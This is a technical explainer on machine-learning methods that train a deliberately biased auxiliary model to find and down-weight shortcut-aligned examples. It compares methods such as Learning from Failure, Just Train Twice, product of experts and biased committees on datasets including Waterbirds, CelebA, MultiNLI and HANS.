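Learning from Failure also changes its weights throughout training, but in the opposite direction. In the made-up example above, the weight of the conflicting image rose from 0.77 to 0.97 as the main model learned it, because the main model's loss is in the denominator. The weight falls only if the biased model starts to fit the image, and generalised cross-entropy slows this. Liu and colleagues still object that updating two models in alternation generally makes training unstable. They did not test this by freezing the weights of Learning from Failure, so it is unclear how much of the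 difference in accuracy between the two methods comes from when the weights are set.

### Results on the four common datasets

Liu and colleagues compared all of these methods on the same four datasets. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.6% (97.3%) | 47.2% (95.6%) | 67.9% (82.4%) | 57.4% (92.6%) |
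| CVaR DRO | 75.9% (96.0%) | 64.4% (82.5%) | 68.0% (82.0%) | 60.5% (92.5%) |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% (91.2%) | 77.2% (85.1%) | 70.2% (80.8%) | 58.8% (92.5%) |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% (93.3%) | 81.1% (88.0%) | 72.6% (78.6%) | 69.3% (91.1%) |
| Group DRO (uses group labels) | 91.4% (93.5%) | 88.9% (92.9%) | 77.7% (81.4%) | 69.9% (88.9%) |

CVaR DRO improves worst-group accuracy over standard training by at most about three points, except on CelebA, where it raises worst-group accuracy by 17 points and lowers average accuracy by 13. Just Train Twice improves worst-group accuracy by 5 to 34 points.

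In the table, Just Train Twice closes an average of 75% of the gap between standard training and Group DRO, ranging from 48% on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments. Learning from Failure closes 72% of the gap on CelebA and between 11% and 29% on the other three datasets.

The 95% on CivilComments is less impressive than it looks. Group DRO can't handle the dataset's 16 overlapping groups, so Liu and colleagues ran it on four coarser ones, which probably made it easier to match. They also point out that balancing toxic and non-toxic comments, without any biased model, does about as well as Group DRO there.

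The standard-training figures are about 13 points higher on Waterbirds, and 6 points higher on CelebA, than those Sagawa and colleagues reported. This is probably because Liu and colleagues chose the settings of every method, including standard training, by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. All the methods depend heavily on that set's group labels, so "no group labels" in descriptions of Just Train Twice refers only to the training data.

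Liu and colleagues tuned q for Learning from Failure on each dataset and chose 0.5 on Waterbirds and CelebA, 0.1 on MultiNLI and 0.00001 on CivilComments. At q = 0.1, an example with p = 0.1 keeps 79% of its cross-entropy gradient, and at q = 0.00001 it keeps practically all of it. The best version of the method on CivilComments therefore trained its biased model with practically ordinary cross-entropy, and it gained only 1.4 points over standard training.

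These accuracies are only indirect evidence that the flagged examples conflict with the shortcut. The main model can benefit from a flagged set with many false positives if rare groups are over-represented in it. In Waterbirds, for example, about half of the flagged images show waterbirds on water, which agree with the shortcut.

### How researchers use the methods in 2025 and 2026

Both methods have become standard points of comparison. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) includes repeating flagged examples and training a second model among its baselines. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) describes Just Train Twice alongside a later, related method, Automatic Feature Reweighting, which retrains only the last layer of the first model, with weights that depend on the loss. The paper also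 criticises researchers for evaluating many such methods with validation data in which they already know all the relevant groups.

A biased model can also supply missing shortcut labels. Creager and colleagues used a standard model's errors to infer group labels in the same year that Just Train Twice appeared. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to pruning, which means removing parts of a trained network. Their method searches an ordinary network for a smaller one that relies less on the shortcut, and it normally needs a shortcut label for every training image. To avoid needing these labels on CelebA, they train a second network of the same design for one epoch and use its prediction for each image as a stand-in label. If this network predicts "not blond" for a blond man, his image gets the same stand-in label as the mostly male group that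 the network associates with dark hair.

With two classes, these stand-in labels carry the same information as the error set, because a wrong prediction can only be the other class. With ten classes, they carry more information. For example, if a biased digit classifier predicts zero for a red seven, this suggests that the image shares its shortcut with the zeros.

Accuracy on the balanced CelebA test was 87.5% with the stand-in labels, 76.5% for the original network, and about 90% with the real gender labels. The 87.5% is an average over the three best runs, so it probably overstates the method's accuracy somewhat.

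De Moura Matos and colleagues also list results for the older methods. On CivilComments, Just Train Twice has a worst-group accuracy of 67.8%, against 59.6% for standard training. Learning from Failure is less reliable. On a version of MNIST where the background colour is the shortcut, it scores 95.1% when 99% of the images are aligned, against 88.9% for standard training. When 99.7% are aligned, it scores 63.7%, against 66.1% for standard training.

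Learning from Failure does worse on Multi-Color MNIST, where the left and right halves of the background have separate colours and both predict the digit. Standard training gets 30.3% accuracy on images where only the left colour conflicts with the digit and 97.2% where only the right one does. Learning from Failure gets 98.6% and 4.7%. This is probably because the biased model relies on the left colour, so the method gives extra weight to images where that colour conflicts. The right colour still predicts the digit in most of those images, so the main model learns it instead.

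In *EMO-Debias*, Lin, Chou and colleagues (2025) tested 13 methods on recognising emotion in speech, with the speaker's gender as the shortcut. They trained on podcast recordings and on sentences read by actors, and skewed the data so that each emotion had 20 recordings of one gender for every recording of the other. The podcast data, for example, had 218 fearful recordings of women and 10 of men. Roughly 5% of the recordings were therefore conflicting, as in Waterbirds.

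Listeners often disagree about emotions, so the labels here are the shares of listeners who heard each one. Lin and colleagues adapt generalised cross-entropy by computing it separately for each emotion and weighting it by that emotion's share:

sum over emotions of (share of listeners) × (1 − p^q) ÷ q

The speech adaptation keeps q = 0.7, the relative-difficulty weight and the moving average from the original method. Both models are small classifiers on top of a large speech network (WavLM or XLSR) with frozen parameters.

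The main measure is the gap between men and women in the true-positive rate, which is how often the model detects an emotion that is present. It combines the gaps for all the emotions into one number.

| Speech network and data | Standard training | Learning from Failure | Reweighting with gender labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM, podcasts | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| WavLM, actors | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
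| XLSR, podcasts | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| XLSR, actors | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

Lin and colleagues rate Learning from Failure among the most robust methods they tested because it narrowed the gaps with little loss of accuracy. But most of the improvements are very small. With WavLM on the actors' recordings, three of the four fairness measures were unchanged to two decimal places. Giving more weight to the rarer gender, which requires gender labels, cut the gap by between 39% and 61%.

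## How is a language model weakened on purpose?

Learning from Failure weakens the biased model through its loss, and Just Train Twice does so mainly by stopping its training early. NLP researchers have also hidden part of the input from the biased model, trained it on very few examples, or made it very small. They tested these methods mostly on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled entailment, contradiction or neutral. The first sentence in each pair is the premise and the second is the hypothesis. The main model is usually BERT, a pretrained language model with about 110 million parameters.

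Besides negation, word overlap is also a shortcut in MultiNLI. When the two sentences share many words, the label is usually entailment, so a model can often answer correctly without working out what they mean. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built a test set called HANS to expose this. Each of its 30,000 hypotheses uses only words from its premise, but half do not follow from it. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". A model that relied only on word overlap would label every pair as entailment and score 50%.

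### Hiding part of the input

The oldest of these methods gives the biased model too little information to do the task. In *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, He, Zha and Wang (2019) fine-tuned BERT on the hypotheses alone. It reached 52.5% accuracy on MultiNLI, compared with 35.4% for always choosing the most common label. Judging whether a hypothesis follows from a premise requires reading both, so the extra accuracy probably comes from the habits of the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses.

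Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, built a different biased model for each shortcut. For the word-overlap shortcut, they used a linear classifier with five features, such as the percentage of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. For questions about pictures, the biased model received only the question type, which corresponds to the first few words (such as "What color is").

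This recipe requires the designer to already suspect where the shortcut lies. He et al. show what happens when that suspicion is slightly wrong. They trained BERT on MultiNLI with different biased models and tested it on the non-entailed HANS pairs. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Biased model | Same words, different order | Hypothesis is a stretch of the premise | Hypothesis is a clause of the premise |
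|---|---|---|---|
| none (standard training) | 7.8 | 0.4 | 11.9 |
| hypothesis only | 79.8 | 23.7 | 40.8 |
| hand-picked features, including word overlap | 70.9 | 41.2 | 61.0 |

The hand-picked features helped more on two of the three kinds of pair. As He and colleagues explain, the hypothesis-only model cannot detect word overlap because it never sees the premise, so the large gain from using it in the first column is surprising. The gain can hardly come from flagging pairs with high overlap, so a main model can improve on a test for one shortcut even when the biased model does not rely on that shortcut.

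The suspicion about the shortcut can still be fairly vague. In another test, He and colleagues inserted a label word, such as "contradiction", at the start of each hypothesis in SNLI, a similar dataset. They again used the hypothesis-only model, as if they knew only that the shortcut was somewhere in the hypothesis. When the inserted word matched the correct label in 90% of the training pairs, the accuracy of the standard models fell by about 20 points. With the biased model's help, accuracy fell by at most about 5 points.

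### Training on few examples

If researchers don't suspect a particular shortcut, they can restrict the biased model's training instead of its input. In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) assume that a pretrained model learns surface patterns after seeing very few examples and learns the task itself later.

To test this, they planted a shortcut in MultiNLI by adding a number code to the hypothesis in 30% of the training pairs, with 0 for contradiction, 1 for entailment and 2 for neutral. The code matched the label in 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of these pairs, depending on the version of the dataset. They then trained BERT on the whole dataset and tracked its accuracy on two test sets, one where every code was right and one where every code was wrong.

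Early in training, BERT reached about 100% on the aligned test and fell to almost 0% on the conflicting one. This happened in all four versions, most clearly when 90% of the codes were right. But a single added number is probably easier to learn than most real shortcuts, so we should not expect such a clean separation on ordinary data.

These results suggest that a copy of the main model makes a good biased model if its training stops after a few thousand examples. But the researchers also need its probabilities, which were not usable at first. After one pass over 5,000 examples, the model gave most of its predicted labels a probability of about 0.4, barely above the 0.33 of a random guess among three labels. After three passes over 2,000 examples, most predictions were highly confident.

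The biased model's confidence matters because the main model's training depends on p, the probability that the biased model gives to the correct label. Suppose a biased model follows the code with low confidence, giving an aligned example p = 0.4 and a conflicting one p = 0.3. If each example's weight is 1 − p, the weights are 0.6 and 0.7, and the main model trains almost as usual. A more confident biased model might give p = 0.95 and p = 0.02, which makes the weights 0.05 and 0.98.

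The two recipes use similar amounts of training, 5,000 examples in one and 6,000, counting repeats, in the other. The added confidence therefore seems to come from repetition, which lets the model overfit the surface patterns in its small sample. In Just Train Twice, overfitting would empty the error set. Here it does little harm, because the biased model scores only training examples outside its own sample, and that sample is about 0.5% of MultiNLI.

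Utama and colleagues also checked whether the result depends on the sample. They trained ten biased models on different random samples of MultiNLI and compared them with two simple hand-built models, one using word overlap and the other only the hypothesis. One of the ten failed to learn anything and guessed at random, which is easy to notice. The others had these accuracies on unseen pairs:

| Hand-built model | Pairs it gets right | Pairs it gets wrong |
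|---|---|---|
| word overlap | 79–85% | 56–59% |
| hypothesis only | 72–77% | 48–50% |

The biased models did worse on pairs where either shortcut fails, so they had learned both shortcuts without anyone specifying them. But they still classified about half of the difficult pairs correctly. If we flagged only the examples such a model misclassifies, we would miss many pairs that conflict with a known shortcut.

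### Using a small network

Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, limit the size of the biased model instead of its data. They train TinyBERT, a pretrained network with two layers and about 4 million parameters, on the same examples as the main model. It reached 67% accuracy on MultiNLI, compared with 84% for BERT. On HANS, it classified 99.8% of the entailed pairs correctly and 0.4% of the others, so it almost always predicted entailment there, as word overlap would suggest.

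Sanh and colleagues also looked at the flagged examples directly. They took 1,000 training pairs that TinyBERT got wrong with high confidence and sorted them by hand:

| TinyBERT's wrong answer | Share of the 1,000 pairs | Share with the matching surface feature |
|---|---|---|
| contradiction | 46% | 43% have a negation in the hypothesis |
| entailment | 51% | 43% have at least five words in common |
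| neutral | 3% | – |

Both columns give shares of all 1,000 pairs, so about 86% of the errors fit one of the two known shortcuts. In one of these pairs, the premise describes New Kingston as a commercial centre with few attractions, and the hypothesis describes it as having many. TinyBERT predicted entailment because the sentences share so many words. We don't know how common five shared words are in MultiNLI as a whole, so we can't calculate how much more common the shortcuts are among these errors than in the full dataset. Sanh and colleagues also noticed that TinyBERT often predicted contradiction when the hypothesis contained words such as "dull" or "boring", which suggests a shortcut they had not been looking for.

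A biased model can also be too large. When Sanh and colleagues replaced TinyBERT with a network of 41.4 million parameters, the main model classified 97% of the non-entailed HANS pairs correctly, but only 3% of the entailed ones and 28% of ordinary MultiNLI pairs. The larger network classified most training pairs correctly and confidently, so the main model learned mainly from the rest. As a result, it labeled almost every HANS pair non-entailed, the reverse of the overlap rule.

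Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, had the same problem. When they trained a small model first and froze it, the main model always did poorly, sometimes close to random guessing. Their small models were probably strong enough to learn much more than the shortcut. Their solution was to train a small and a large model together, using the loss

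(loss of the two models' combined prediction) + 0.2 × (loss of the small model alone)

The second term trains the small model to predict the label by itself, so it tends to learn the simple patterns. The large model improves the combined prediction most by learning what the small one cannot. To keep them from learning the same thing, the method repeatedly refits each model's top layer to predict the label on its own. If both models contained the same information, their combined prediction would count it twice, and the loss would push one of them to drop it.

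On HANS, joint training raised the large model's accuracy from 61.0% to 64.4%, while its accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs fell from 84.3% to 83.3%. On a set of questions about pictures where the usual answers differ from those in training, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 68.4%. Clark and colleagues used the weight of 0.2 on every task. The method does not require knowing what the shortcut is, but they chose this weight using development data on which the shortcuts fail.

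The main models in all these language experiments were about BERT's size or smaller. A much larger pretrained model might learn part of the real task from 2,000 examples. Like the 41-million-parameter network, it would then be too good to serve as a biased model, and researchers would have to choose the sample size and network size again.

### From probabilities to training signals

The simplest way to use a frozen biased model is to throw away every example it gets right. When He and colleagues tried this with the hand-picked features, BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 84.5% to 51.7%, and on HANS it almost always answered that the hypothesis did not follow. Among the examples an overlap model gets wrong, pairs with many shared words are mostly not entailments, so word overlap still predicts the label, but in the opposite direction.

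Most researchers therefore keep all the examples and use the biased model's probabilities to adjust what the main model learns from each. Let b_j be the biased model's probability for label j, and m_j the main model's. The correct label is c, so p = b_c.

**Reweighting** multiplies the ordinary loss on each example by 1 − p:

loss = −(1 − p) × ln m_c

**Product of experts** multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

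combined_j = (m_j × b_j) ÷ (sum over all labels k of m_k × b_k)

loss = −ln combined_c

Training changes only the main model, which then makes its predictions alone on test data.

**Confidence regularisation** comes from an earlier paper by the same group, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), *Mind the Trade-off*. It first trains a teacher, a copy of the main model, in the standard way. The teacher's probabilities t_j then replace the correct labels as the training targets, but the method flattens them when p is high:

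target_j = t_j^(1−p) ÷ (sum over all labels k of t_k^(1−p))

loss = −(sum over all labels j of target_j × ln m_j)

If the teacher gives the correct label a probability of 0.94 and the other two 0.03 each, the target for the correct label is 0.93 when p = 0.05 but only 0.41 when p = 0.9. The main model still trains on every example, but it learns to predict less confidently on those that the biased model gets right with high confidence.

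Reweighting and confidence regularisation use only p, the probability the biased model gives the correct label, so they lose some of the information in its output. Clark and colleagues showed this by adding a code to MultiNLI hypotheses that matched the correct label only 3% of the time, which helps a model rule out one of the three labels. A biased model that uses the code splits its probability between the other two, so p is about 0.5 for almost every example and reweighting has almost no effect. When the codes were random at test time, accuracy was 68.1% with standard training, 70.4% with reweighting and 77.3% with product of experts, which uses the probabilities of all three labels.

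### One example through the product of experts

Suppose the training pair "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor" is labeled neutral. A biased model that relies on word overlap might assign probabilities of 0.90 to entailment, 0.05 to neutral and 0.05 to contradiction. Halfway through training, the main model assigns 0.30 to entailment, 0.60 to neutral and 0.10 to contradiction.

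1. Multiplying label by label gives 0.270 for entailment, 0.030 for neutral and 0.005 for contradiction.
2. These add up to 0.305, and dividing by the sum gives 0.885, 0.098 and 0.016.
3. The loss is −ln 0.098, or about 2.3. The main model alone would have a loss of −ln 0.60, or about 0.5.

The example's influence on the main model, measured by the size of its gradient, is 1 − 0.098, or about 0.90, compared with 0.40 in standard training. The table compares this case with three others, using made-up probabilities.

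| Example | Biased model's p | Main model's p | Combined p | Pull in standard training | Pull with product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting, halfway through training | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Conflicting, later | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Aligned | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Biased model has no idea | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The conflicting pair continues to affect training even when the main model is 95% sure of the right answer, because the main model has to outweigh the biased model's confident mistake. The aligned pair has little effect even though the main model is still unsure. He et al. show that, at the extremes, the gradient is zero if the biased model is certain and correct, and the same as in standard training if the biased model gives every label the same probability.

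Multiplying the probabilities is mathematically justified by the assumption that, once the label is known, the shortcut carries no information about the rest of the input. Clark and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption fails. They added a code that usually matched the label and a marker, visible only to the main model, that showed when the code was random. When the code was random, the main model gave the label it indicated an average probability of 22.5%, while an unbiased model would give it about 33%. The main model had learned to cancel out the biased model's mistakes, which left it biased against that label.

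Their solution, the learned-mixin, replaces b_j with b_j^g, where the main model computes g for each example. If g is 0, the biased model has no influence. In the test with the marker, the learned-mixin raised accuracy with random codes to 75.8%, from 71.9% with the plain product. But on some real datasets, g drifted towards zero and the main model learned the shortcut. Clark and colleagues added a penalty to prevent this, but they chose its strength on the test sets, so the results with the penalty are probably too optimistic.

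### Annealing

All three methods reduce what the main model learns from aligned examples. A biased model that picks up several shortcuts flags more examples as easy, so the loss is greater when nobody has chosen the shortcut in advance. Utama and colleagues therefore weaken the biased model's influence gradually during training. At step t of T, they replace its probabilities with

b_j^α ÷ (sum over all labels k of b_k^α), where α = 1 − t(1 − a) ÷ T

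The exponent α falls from 1 at the start of training to a at the end. If a is 0, the biased model's probabilities are all equal by the end, and every example has the same weight. Utama and colleagues use a = 0.8, a mild change. In the example above, the biased model's probability for entailment would fall from 0.90 to 0.83, so the reweighting factor of an aligned pair would rise from 0.10 to 0.17.

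They also tried smaller values of a on Quora Question Pairs, where the task is to decide whether two questions are duplicates. Performance on examples that conflict with the shortcut fell as a decreased and matched standard training at a = 0, so the main model can evidently still learn the shortcut late in training. Sanh and colleagues get a similar compromise by adding 0.3 times the ordinary loss to the product-of-experts loss throughout training. On MultiNLI, this recovered about two of the three points of accuracy lost with the product-of-experts loss alone, but accuracy on the non-entailed HANS pairs fell from 56% to 41%.

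### Does it help to know the shortcut?

Utama and colleagues compared biased models trained on 2,000 random examples with ones built specifically to use word overlap. BERT with standard training scored 61.5% on HANS and 84.5% on MultiNLI.

| Method | HANS, known shortcut | HANS, unknown shortcut | HANS, unknown shortcut with annealing | MultiNLI, unknown shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 69.2% | 68.6% | 69.7% | 81.4% |
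| Product of experts | 67.9% | 68.5% | 66.8% | 80.7% |
| Confidence regularisation | 69.1% | 67.7% | 67.1% | 83.9% |

Not knowing the shortcut made little difference to HANS scores. The known-shortcut figures come from earlier papers, whose BERT models scored 62.4% (for the first two rows) and 61.1% (for the third), so differences of about a point mean little. HANS results also vary between runs. In *Mind the Trade-off*, product of experts with a known shortcut scored 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points over five runs.

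A biased model trained on random examples may also help with shortcuts that nobody targeted. Utama and colleagues tested their confidence-regularised models on four other datasets for the same task. Compared with standard training, using the word-overlap model raised accuracy on two of them and lowered it on the other two. Using the model trained on random examples raised accuracy on all four, by 1.1 points on average.

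Performance drops much more on Quora Question Pairs. On duplicate pairs, BERT's F1 score was 87.9 with standard training. Product of experts lowered it to 84.3 when the shortcut was known and 77.4 when it was not, though annealing raised the latter to 80.7. But the F1 score on non-duplicates in PAWS, a test set of question pairs with nearly the same words, rose from 17.6 to 61.2 when the shortcut was known and 69.4 when it was not.

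Utama and colleagues had seen a similar loss with a known shortcut and looked for the cause. A biased model that used only word overlap could solve almost 80% of the Quora training examples, and it gave the correct label a probability above 0.8 in 53% of them, compared with 12% in MultiNLI. This left too few examples to give the main model enough training signal. Confidence regularisation kept more of that signal, and accuracy on the duplicates fell from 88.4% to 85.0%, compared with 80.8% for product of experts. Two questions with the same meaning often share many words, so word overlap is partly legitimate evidence on this task. A high p shows only that an example is easy for the biased model, and many of the easy Quora examples also teach the main model what duplicates look like.

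## How can a biased model be made to follow the shortcut more closely?

An ordinary network also learns some of the intended feature, so it classifies some shortcut-conflicting examples correctly and they are missing from its error set. Nam and colleagues reduced this problem by training with generalised cross-entropy, but did not remove it.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) compared Learning from Failure with its usual biased model against a version whose biased model had access to the shortcut labels. They used Colored MNIST and BFFHQ, a set of face photographs where the label is whether the person is young or old and the shortcut is gender. In both datasets, 1% of the training images conflict with the shortcut. The usual biased model did better on a test set where the shortcut was useless, so it had learned more of the intended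 feature. As a result, the example weights separated aligned from conflicting images less clearly, and the main model was less accurate.

### Changing what the biased model trains on

The biased model learns the intended feature partly from the conflicting examples in its own training data. For a model meant to learn colour, a red seven among red zeros acts like a mislabelled image. Lee and colleagues tested this by removing known conflicting images from the biased model's training set, while still training the main model on everything. The table shows the main model's accuracy on a test set without the shortcut. In Dogs & Cats, the shortcut is the animal's colour.

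| Aligned images kept | Conflicting images kept | Colored MNIST | BFFHQ | Dogs & Cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 58.48% | 62.10% | 53.10% |
| 100% | 60% | 73.87% | 73.96% | 71.00% |
| 100% | 20% | 81.58% | 79.36% | 79.22% |
| 60% | 20% | 75.75% | 75.88% | 63.86% |
| 20% | 20% | 63.21% | 69.12% | 60.78% |

Removing 80% of the conflicting images raised accuracy by 17 to 26 points. Also removing 80% of the aligned images lost most of that gain, because the biased model needs many aligned images to learn the shortcut. The last row has the same proportion of conflicting images as the first, but its accuracy is 5 to 8 points higher, probably because a network learns less of the intended feature from a smaller dataset.

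Normally nobody knows which images to remove, so Lee and colleagues find them with a preliminary round of biased models. Their method, BiasEnsemble, has four steps:

1. Train five networks from different random starting points with generalised cross-entropy, for 1,000 steps each (the main training takes 50,000).
2. For each network, count an image as aligned if its correct label gets a probability of at least 0.99, and as conflicting otherwise.
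3. Drop every image that at least three of the five networks count as conflicting.
4. Train the biased model on the remaining images with ordinary cross-entropy, and the main model on all images with the weights from Learning from Failure.

The biased model never trains on the dropped images, so it cannot memorise them, and their loss and weight should stay high.

Lee and colleagues use five networks because a shortcut such as gender has several visible features. Heat maps of the most influential image regions showed that one network relied mainly on the lips and another on the hair. On Dogs & Cats, a filter based on one network gave 76.98% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 6.63 points between runs, while a filter based on five gave 81.52%, with a standard deviation of 1.13 points.

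The next table shows what the five-network filter kept when 1% of the images conflicted with the shortcut. The last two columns give the accuracy of Learning from Failure without and with the filter.

| Dataset | Aligned kept | Conflicting kept | Conflicting share after filtering | Accuracy without filter | Accuracy with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 99.96% | 1.42% | 0.01% | 76.81% | 81.17% |
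| BFFHQ | 92.22% | 24.37% | 0.27% | 69.24% | 75.08% |
| Dogs & Cats | 88.60% | 9.50% | 0.11% | 71.72% | 81.52% |
| Biased Action Recognition | 98.39% | 51.42% | 0.53% | 70.16% | 73.36% |

The gain was smallest on Biased Action Recognition, where the filter removed only half of the conflicting images. All the accuracies are somewhat optimistic, because Lee and colleagues report each run's best test accuracy. They also tried averaging five biased models without removing any images, but this worked less well because each model kept learning the intended feature from the conflicting images.

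*Learning Debiased Classifier with Biased Committee* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) also uses several biased classifiers, but turns their votes directly into weights. It uses several because a single classifier is unstable. On CelebA, the share of blond men in one classifier's error set changed a lot with the learning rate, and by up to 4 percentage points when only the random starting parameters changed.

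Their committee for CelebA has 40 small classifiers, each trained on its own random subset of 300 images. A random 300 CelebA images contain between two and three blond men on average, so most of the classifiers see almost nothing that contradicts the shortcut. The weight of an image in the main model's training is

weight = 1 ÷ (share of the classifiers that label it correctly + 0.02)

An image that all 40 classifiers get wrong has a weight of 50. The weight drops to 22 if one classifier is right, 1.9 if half are, and 0.98 if all are. The weighting therefore emphasizes images that nearly all the classifiers get wrong, and one unusually good or bad classifier has less influence than it would alone.

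After a few epochs, the committee also starts learning from the main model. Each classifier continues to train on its own subset but also learns to match the main model's probabilities on the other images. When the main model has learned to handle a conflicting image, more of the classifiers get it right and its weight falls. Kim and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on CelebA:

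| Number of biased classifiers | Their training data | Learn from the main model? | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (standard training) | – | – | 38.5% ± 4.1 |
| 1 | all images | no | 64.1% ± 2.4 |
| 1 | random subset | no | 72.7% ± 11.7 |
| 1 | random subset | yes | 77.9% ± 3.1 |
| 40 | random subsets | no | 81.3% ± 2.3 |
| 40 | random subsets | yes | 85.5% ± 1.4 |

Training one classifier on a subset improved the average but made the result depend heavily on which images were in the subset. Using 40 classifiers reduced this variation.

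All the classifiers in the table share a frozen image network that learned its features from CelebA without labels. When Kim and colleagues used a network trained on the hair-colour labels instead, the full method reached only 61.1%, with a standard deviation of 24.4 points. They also chose the settings on a validation set containing only conflicting images, which requires group labels. On ImageNet-9, a nine-class version of ImageNet, the committee did not improve on standard training with the same kind of features (93.0% against 93.2% on the test without the shortcut).

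*Medical Image Debiasing by Learning Adaptive Agreement from a Biased Council* (2024) applies the committee idea to medical images. On the SbP dataset with 99% aligned images, its method was 81.2% accurate on conflicting images, compared with 64.4% for Learning from Failure. With 95% aligned images, Learning from Failure did better on conflicting images (86.4% against 73.6%), though the committee method was 15 points better on aligned images. A committee may matter most when conflicting examples are very rare, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

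### Changing the model or its input

Another approach is to limit what the network can learn. Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, in *FACTS*, do this with very strong weight decay, the kind of parameter penalty that Just Train Twice also uses:

loss = average cross-entropy + λ × (sum of the squared parameters)

With a large penalty weight λ, the network can fit only a simple rule, which should be the shortcut if the shortcut is easier to learn. Each class appears equally often in training, because a heavily penalised network otherwise tends to predict the largest class for every example.

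To choose λ, Yenamandra and colleagues train a network for each of several values and stop each at its highest training accuracy. Within each class, they compute the variance of p, the probability that the network gives to the correct label. They pick the λ with the highest variance averaged over classes. If 95% of the images in a class are aligned with the shortcut, a network that follows the shortcut perfectly gives those images p = 1 and the others p = 0, so the variance is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. A network that has fitted every image gives them all p close to 1, so the variance is almost zero.

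This rule needs no group labels, but it assumes that the network's errors come from the shortcut. A network that confidently misclassified half of each class for any other reason would have a variance of 0.25, far higher than that of the network that follows the shortcut perfectly in this example.

Yenamandra and colleagues tested the method on NICO++, photographs of six kinds of object in six contexts, such as grass or water. In the hardest version, each context predicts one class 95% of the time. They ranked the training images from lowest to highest p and computed the average precision, which is 1 if all the conflicting images come first.

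| How the biased model is trained | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.14 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 0.13 |
| Squared loss with auxiliary variables (Li and colleagues) | 0.22 |
| Only the last layer trained | 0.25 |
| Strong weight decay | 0.31 |

This measures detection directly, not through a main model. Generalised cross-entropy, which Nam and colleagues found essential on Colored MNIST, had no effect here. Strong weight decay more than doubled the score, to 0.31, but many aligned images still rank above conflicting ones.

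Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, try to remove the intended feature from the input. They start from CLIP, a pretrained model that turns both images and text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that a photograph ends up close to a description of it. The embedding of "a photo of a waterbird" gives a direction that stands for the class. If the rows of a matrix Z are the embeddings of the class names, then

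Π = I − Zᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹Z

is the matrix that removes everything along those directions. For each image embedding x, the biased model is a linear classifier on Πx, the part that is left. An image counts as conflicting if this classifier gets it wrong.

During training, Zhu and colleagues add the logarithm of each class's share of the data to that class's score. In Waterbirds, this raises the landbird score by about 1.2 relative to the waterbird score. The classifier then doesn't have to learn that landbirds are more common, and it is less likely to mistakenly flag waterbirds on water as shortcut-conflicting.

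Their argument for the projection concerns linear regression. Let γ be the weight of the shortcut when the model has all the intended features, and γ′ its weight after the projection. Then

γ′ = γ + (r_s · r_o) ÷ (r_s · r_s)

Here r_s is the part of the shortcut that the remaining features cannot predict, and r_o is the part of the removed features' contribution to the prediction that they cannot predict. Suppose the classes are balanced, the label and the shortcut are each coded as +1 or −1, and the two agree in 95% of the examples. If the full model uses only the intended feature, γ is 0. Completely removing that feature raises the shortcut's weight to 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. But if the remaining features still reveal the bird, for example through its beak or feet, r_o is close to zero and the shortcut's weight barely rises.

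The formula also assumes that the projection doesn't affect the shortcut, which is doubtful for CLIP. Zhu and colleagues labelled Waterbirds images by the closest class name, without any training, and the smaller of their two main CLIP models had an accuracy of 92.4% on average but 54.2% on the worst group. The class-name directions therefore probably contain some information about the background too, so removing them would weaken the shortcut as well as the information about the bird.

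To test how much the projection helps, Zhu and colleagues trained the main model with and without it, and also with the true group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy with the smaller CLIP model.

| How the groups are identified | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased model without projection | 81.6% | 70.0% | 89.2% |
| Biased model with projection | 84.3% | 91.1% | 90.8% |
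| True group labels | 86.8% | 91.5% | 91.3% |

The projection made a large difference on CelebA and a small one on the other two datasets. Zhu and colleagues also found that the projected model's flags had higher precision and recall for the worst group than those of Just Train Twice.

### Using the biased model's confidence

Han, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Disagreement Probability*, use the biased model's probabilities instead of a list of its errors. Their goal is to minimise whichever is higher, the average loss on aligned examples or the average loss on conflicting ones. If the loss on conflicting examples is always higher, this is the same as training only on them. Without group labels, Han and colleagues estimate the chance that an example conflicts by the chance that the biased model disagrees with its label, 1 − p. They then draw training examples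 for the main model with probability

(1 − p) ÷ (sum of 1 − p over all training examples)

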